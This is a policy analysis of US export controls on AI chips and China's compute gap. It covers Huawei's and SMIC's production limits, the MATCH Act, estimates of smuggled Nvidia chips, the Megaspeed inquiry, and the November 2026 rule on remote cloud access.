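Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia by 2028, even though Chinese HBM production will grow quickly. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total computing power output in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

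Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 processors, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But satellite images suggest that even its flagship AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

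Huawei also isn't taking many of Nvidia's customers outside China. In September, it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This weakens a common argument against export controls, that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips instead. The argument may become stronger if Chinese supply catches up with demand.

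A small share of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing power. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 production is equal to 88,000 H100s. Running at a third of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. A real project would be harder, because Huawei designed half of these chips for reading prompts and its software wastes more of their speed. Even so, China can probably train strong models on its own hardware. The controls do more to limit how many such models it can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve.

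### Controls on chipmaking machines

Chinese companies still depend on foreign machines, so equipment controls matter for all three products, though they affect processors most directly. Export rules keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and creates another chance for error.

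SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to get around the limit on density by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip to use this method is not due until 2030.

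SMIC has kept adding capacity despite the equipment controls. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's advanced output will grow by nearly 80 per cent between the end of 2025 and 2027. The controls have mostly limited how good each chip can be, so counts of wafers and chips overstate China's progress.

CXMT can make good ordinary DRAM with DUV machines. Its foreign rivals use extreme ultraviolet machines for some layers of their newest memory, which lets them fit more data on each wafer. HBM also needs specialised wiring and stacking tools, some of which the December 2024 rules restricted. These limits on its equipment may explain CXMT's low yields, but companies often have low yields when they first make a product, even with the best machines.

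### The MATCH Act

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each have their own export control lists and licences for chipmaking machines, so a Chinese factory can sometimes buy equipment from one country that another would block. Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close those gaps.

As introduced, the bill would ban all sales to China of "chokepoint" machines that it cannot make itself, such as immersion DUV systems. It would also cut off five companies (CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong) from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Allies would have 150 days to make progress on matching rules. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign machines that contain American technology.

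ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the limits on servicing are critical. A ban on new machines slows expansion, but a ban on servicing could reduce what existing factories make, because lithography machines need regular repairs and spare parts. Chinese engineers could do some of this work, and factories could stockpile parts before a ban took effect, so output would probably decline gradually.

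Lawmakers have since weakened the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an early amendment removed a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the version in the defence bill that House Republicans released on 8 December is also softer than the original. He told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still block several important advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China.

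The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. The Dutch lithography company ASML got about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers, and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) also reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The House text, which came out after the article, still includes the measure, but it may not pass.

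Beijing says American chip restrictions threaten global supply chains, and on memory it has a point (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Suppose a servicing ban cut CXMT's output by a third. If its share of output is close to its 9 per cent share of revenue, the world would lose about 3 per cent of its DRAM. The price would rise by about 11 per cent at an elasticity of demand of 0.3, and by about 46 per cent at the much lower elasticity implied by Gartner's forecast for 2026. Keeping HBM from Huawei this way would therefore raise prices for phone and PC buyers outside China. A narrower ban on HBM tools would avoid most of that increase, but CXMT can use many of the same machines for HBM and ordinary DRAM.

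### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Zhang argues in the *Global Times* that American controls are speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. When Nvidia cannot sell its best products in China, Chinese customers have to try Huawei's, and their orders pay for the next generation. Developers also write software for Chinese chips, which makes it harder for Nvidia to win customers back. The fall in Nvidia's Chinese shipments fits this account.

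Others argue that China would have invested even without export controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and CXMT and YMTC both date from 2016, years before the October 2022 controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that equipment controls have held SMIC at 7 nanometres and that demand for AI computing in China is growing much faster than Huawei can supply it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) likewise concludes that export controls limit the improvements Huawei needs most.

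These arguments are partly about different controls. A ban on selling chips to China creates customers for Chinese chipmakers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder to supply those customers. The United States has done both, so it may have increased Chinese spending on chips while reducing what that spending achieved.

The case that export controls sped up Chinese production is clearest for HBM. Ordinary DRAM is so profitable that a company free to follow the market would have little reason to make HBM if 70 to 80 per cent of its output were defective. CXMT is probably making it now because its Chinese customers cannot easily buy it elsewhere. Without the controls, CXMT might still have entered the market later, as Micron and others did, but with less urgency.

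By contrast, China could import as much ordinary DRAM as it could afford, yet CXMT still expanded. The recent surge in its profits came from AI demand and high prices, so attributing CXMT's growth to export controls credits them with an effect of the shortage.

The effect of American controls on processors is hard to isolate because of Beijing's own policy. China held back most imports of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed them, so that policy, rather than American controls, kept those chips from competing with Huawei's. But Beijing might never have adopted it if the earlier controls had not exposed China's vulnerability.

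Investment records from before and after each control would help settle whether the controls sped up Chinese investment. If companies ordered the machines and approved the factories before October 2022, the controls cannot have caused those investments. Researchers could also compare Chinese spending on advanced chips with spending on older types that the United States did not restrict. A much larger increase in spending on the restricted chips would support the view that the controls sped up investment, although AI demand would also have raised that spending.

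The best way to test whether equipment controls slowed Chinese factories' progress is to compare similar production lines that opened before and after the controls. If newer lines with more Chinese machines have lower yields after the same time in operation, the controls are probably still working. If the yields are similar, Chinese toolmakers have begun to replace the foreign equipment that the controls blocked.

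CXMT's HBM yields will give an earlier indication. A rise to around 70 per cent in 2027 would suggest that its current machines are good enough, in which case Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 might be too low. If yields stay near 30 per cent despite CXMT's enormous profits, the cause is more likely to be a lack of suitable equipment than inexperience.

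## How much restricted computing power escapes the rules?

Chinese companies also use restricted foreign chips, some smuggled into China and some rented in other countries. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought in chips with as much computing power as about 660,000 Nvidia H100s. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Rented chips may have supplied at least as much computing power, and American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent them until November 2026.

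### How researchers count smuggled chips

The figure of 660,000 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two estimates.

Epoch AI estimates that about 530,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China. It started with the allegations in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which added up to nearly 300,000. It then lowered that total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

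The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total smuggled would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1 million at 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's market by the chips each one sells. In 2024, American newspapers found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Many handled a few dozen chips at a time, but one described an order for 2,000. With an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, this method gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

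Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer, faster chips. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its resale method from Grunewald and Fist, so the three estimates are not independent and their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

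### Trade figures and the 1.5 gigawatt estimate

Customs records provide a more independent check. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from American officials. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An H100 equivalent cost about $15,000 to $25,000 in Epoch AI's larger cases, so a $3 billion gap would correspond to 120,000 to 200,000 of them.

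The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The firm tracks the industry with its own data and consistently finds more GPUs leaving factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. Outsiders cannot check most of that data, but the article supports it with public trade figures.

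China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap comes from different recording methods. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy legally. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. The average rose sharply in 2026.

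Nanos and colleagues call the public figures "infallible", which is too strong given these problems. The high prices are good evidence that many of the machines contain AI chips, but they do not give a precise count.

Comparing 1.5 gigawatts with the other estimates requires converting it from electricity to computing power. Based on the power figures given earlier, 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H100s (10.2 kilowatts for eight chips) or 900,000 Blackwell chips (120 kilowatts for a rack of 72). At roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents each, the Blackwell chips would equal about 2.3 million H100s. These numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

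Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the figure to as many as 1.5 million GPUs. That implies 1 kilowatt per GPU, which leaves little or no power for the rest of the server.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
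| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | 1.2–2.3 million (converted) | – |

Much of the gap between the last two rows could come from the extra year. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100 equivalent, that would be 440,000 to 730,000 H100 equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.1 to 1.4 million, close to the lower end of the converted range. The number of chips would be smaller if the $11 billion includes smugglers' mark-ups.

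### What the smuggled chips are worth to China

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only 3 per cent of the world's. They equalled about three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

In principle, 660,000 H100s could form seven clusters of the size discussed earlier, each able to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. However, many of the chips are probably scattered among small buyers, who can use them to run models or do experiments but not to train a leading model. Large shipments matter more for training, and two alleged cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list.

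Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. That does not prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad. But Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents described in Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Moonshot disputes the documents.

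### The main prosecutions

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal smuggling cases since 2025. The amounts that defendants have admitted are much smaller than the amounts that prosecutors and journalists allege:

- **Hao Global:** a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China.
- **Supermicro:** in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker with smuggling. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers, with perhaps 80,000 chips, to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifically traces $510 million of servers to China. These are allegations.
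- **Aperia:** prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of this cloud company of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 chips in the case. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

OBON, a firm in Bangkok, reportedly received the Supermicro servers, according to Grunewald. Running that many servers would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. This is circumstantial evidence that OBON did not keep them all, but it doesn't show where they went.

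### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Whether it also sent chips to China is disputed.

In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not publish a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

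Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told *The Information* that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, though it is unclear how many came from Megaspeed. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports that restricted racks turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to the same former executive.

The official record is more limited. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that agents checked on site in Singapore in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia's contact with investigators affected the case. In its statement, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

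On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

If Nvidia did find all the chips, Epoch AI's list of allegations would shrink by more than a third. Epoch AI's overall estimate would fall by less, because it already includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

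### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A cloud company could therefore rent out chips to customers who were not allowed to buy them.

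Nobody has published a reliable count of how much computing power China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, so a 60 per cent increase would add about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

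ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese companies rent less. It estimated that they had access to 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including Western cloud services, which would leave about 700,000 for rentals if they owned 2 million. Another ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work Chinese AI companies do, came to 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

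### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule restricts rentals by controlling the chips that cloud companies need. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this also applies if the customer is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

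In hardware, the threshold for a group of linked data centres is:

- about 760 H100s
- four racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with a fifth exceeding the limit (72 chips at about 40,000 TPP each, or 2.9 million per rack)
- two racks of the newer GB300 system, with a third exceeding the limit (72 chips at about 60,000 TPP each, or 4.3 million per rack).

Three GB300 racks fit easily in one room. Even if Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were no faster than H100s, they would total almost 180 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers any rental business on Megaspeed's scale but still allows a Chinese start-up to rent a few hundred chips without a licence.

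The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that people see on shopping sites and social media. Operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions. The exemption could be hard to enforce because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The government can add more countries, and says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

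The rule took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster describes some later deadlines:

- **19 December 2026:** a 30-day grace period ends for some shipments that were already on their way.
- **19 January 2027:** public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

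The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced AI models. It continues to apply American controls on foreign-made AI chips worldwide and keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

One large gap remains because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A week before the rule came out, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

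### Reactions and early effects

Suppliers have gone further than the rule, which only requires a licence. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues.

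Cloud companies also face legal uncertainty about their past business. Morrison Foerster says the bureau made "contestable" claims about the legal status of existing data centres that serve Chinese customers, and advises operators to consider challenging those claims in their comments.

Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". President Trump went well beyond the published rule, telling reporters that data centres could not go to other countries "because China will take all of them" and promising large penalties without giving details.

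Supporters inside the administration had pushed for action for months, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of standing in the way. Unusually, the bureau said in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire told the *Wall Street Journal* that this showed Commerce, which is responsible for enforcing the rule, had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

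By 8 December, the rule seemed to be having an effect. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported a shortage of AI chips in China that threatened to slow development there. But smugglers had also begun to look for chips in Europe, which may replace some of the lost supply.

### Does scarcity increase smuggling?

Scarcity makes smuggling more profitable only if it widens the gap between prices in China and elsewhere. Testing whether it does would require monthly prices for the same chip in both places, and no such record seems to exist. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two of its cases, the ratios were about 1.3 and 2.1, but those deals involved different chips, so they do not show a trend.

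The quantities smuggled do not settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. Much of the growth in computing power therefore came from faster chips.

Changes in the rules explain some of the timing of smuggling better than scarcity does. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found at least $1 billion of smuggled chip shipments in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in spring 2025, before the general surge in memory prices began later that year.

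Trade in high-value servers grew in 2026, when memory was very scarce. Some of the increase in trade value may reflect higher server prices rather than more smuggling, because newer servers are more powerful and cost more, and expensive memory raises their price further.

The cases cast doubt on the idea that suppliers turn away suspicious customers when chips are scarce. Grunewald notes that in most of them, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them. Some of these orders date from 2025, when shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were already limiting Nvidia's output. Suppliers could have sold the chips to better-known customers instead.

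The November rule may have widened the price gap by making chips scarcer in China than elsewhere. Better enforcement can therefore raise the profit on each smuggled chip, even while it reduces the number smuggled.

### Can the United States enforce the rules?

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had only about a dozen export control officers overseas to check where chips go, and the one in Singapore covered most of South-East Asia. The number of officers may have changed since then. Dennis notes that the agency's budget is much smaller than the value of the smuggled chips.

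In the Megaspeed case, the government relied on Nvidia to count the chips, though Nvidia had sold many of them and had an interest in the result. A count by independent inspectors would have been more credible, but one officer could not easily check tens of thousands of chips across several countries.

Under the new rule, officials must also review licences for five more countries, investigate who ultimately owns cloud customers and decide which data centres count as linked. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the capacity for this work. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies verify their customers' identities under a "Know Your Customer" scheme like those banks use. Location checks on the chips would also reduce the need for visits.

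If most smuggling involves a few large buyers, as the known cases suggest, a small agency could still achieve a lot by focusing on companies that order thousands of chips without an obvious use for them. However, large schemes are easier to detect, so small ones may account for more of the total than the known cases suggest.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that the United States' lead over China in available computing power would grow from 6 times to 12 times in 2027 if it strictly enforced its limits on smuggling and remote access and also withdrew licences for the H200. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power to use. The estimate combines all three measures, so it does not show how much would come from stopping smuggling alone.

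Rhodium also considers letting Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers while closing the unregulated routes. Officials could probably monitor a few American companies more easily than hundreds of foreign data centres. But China would get more computing power, and the American lead would shrink from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.
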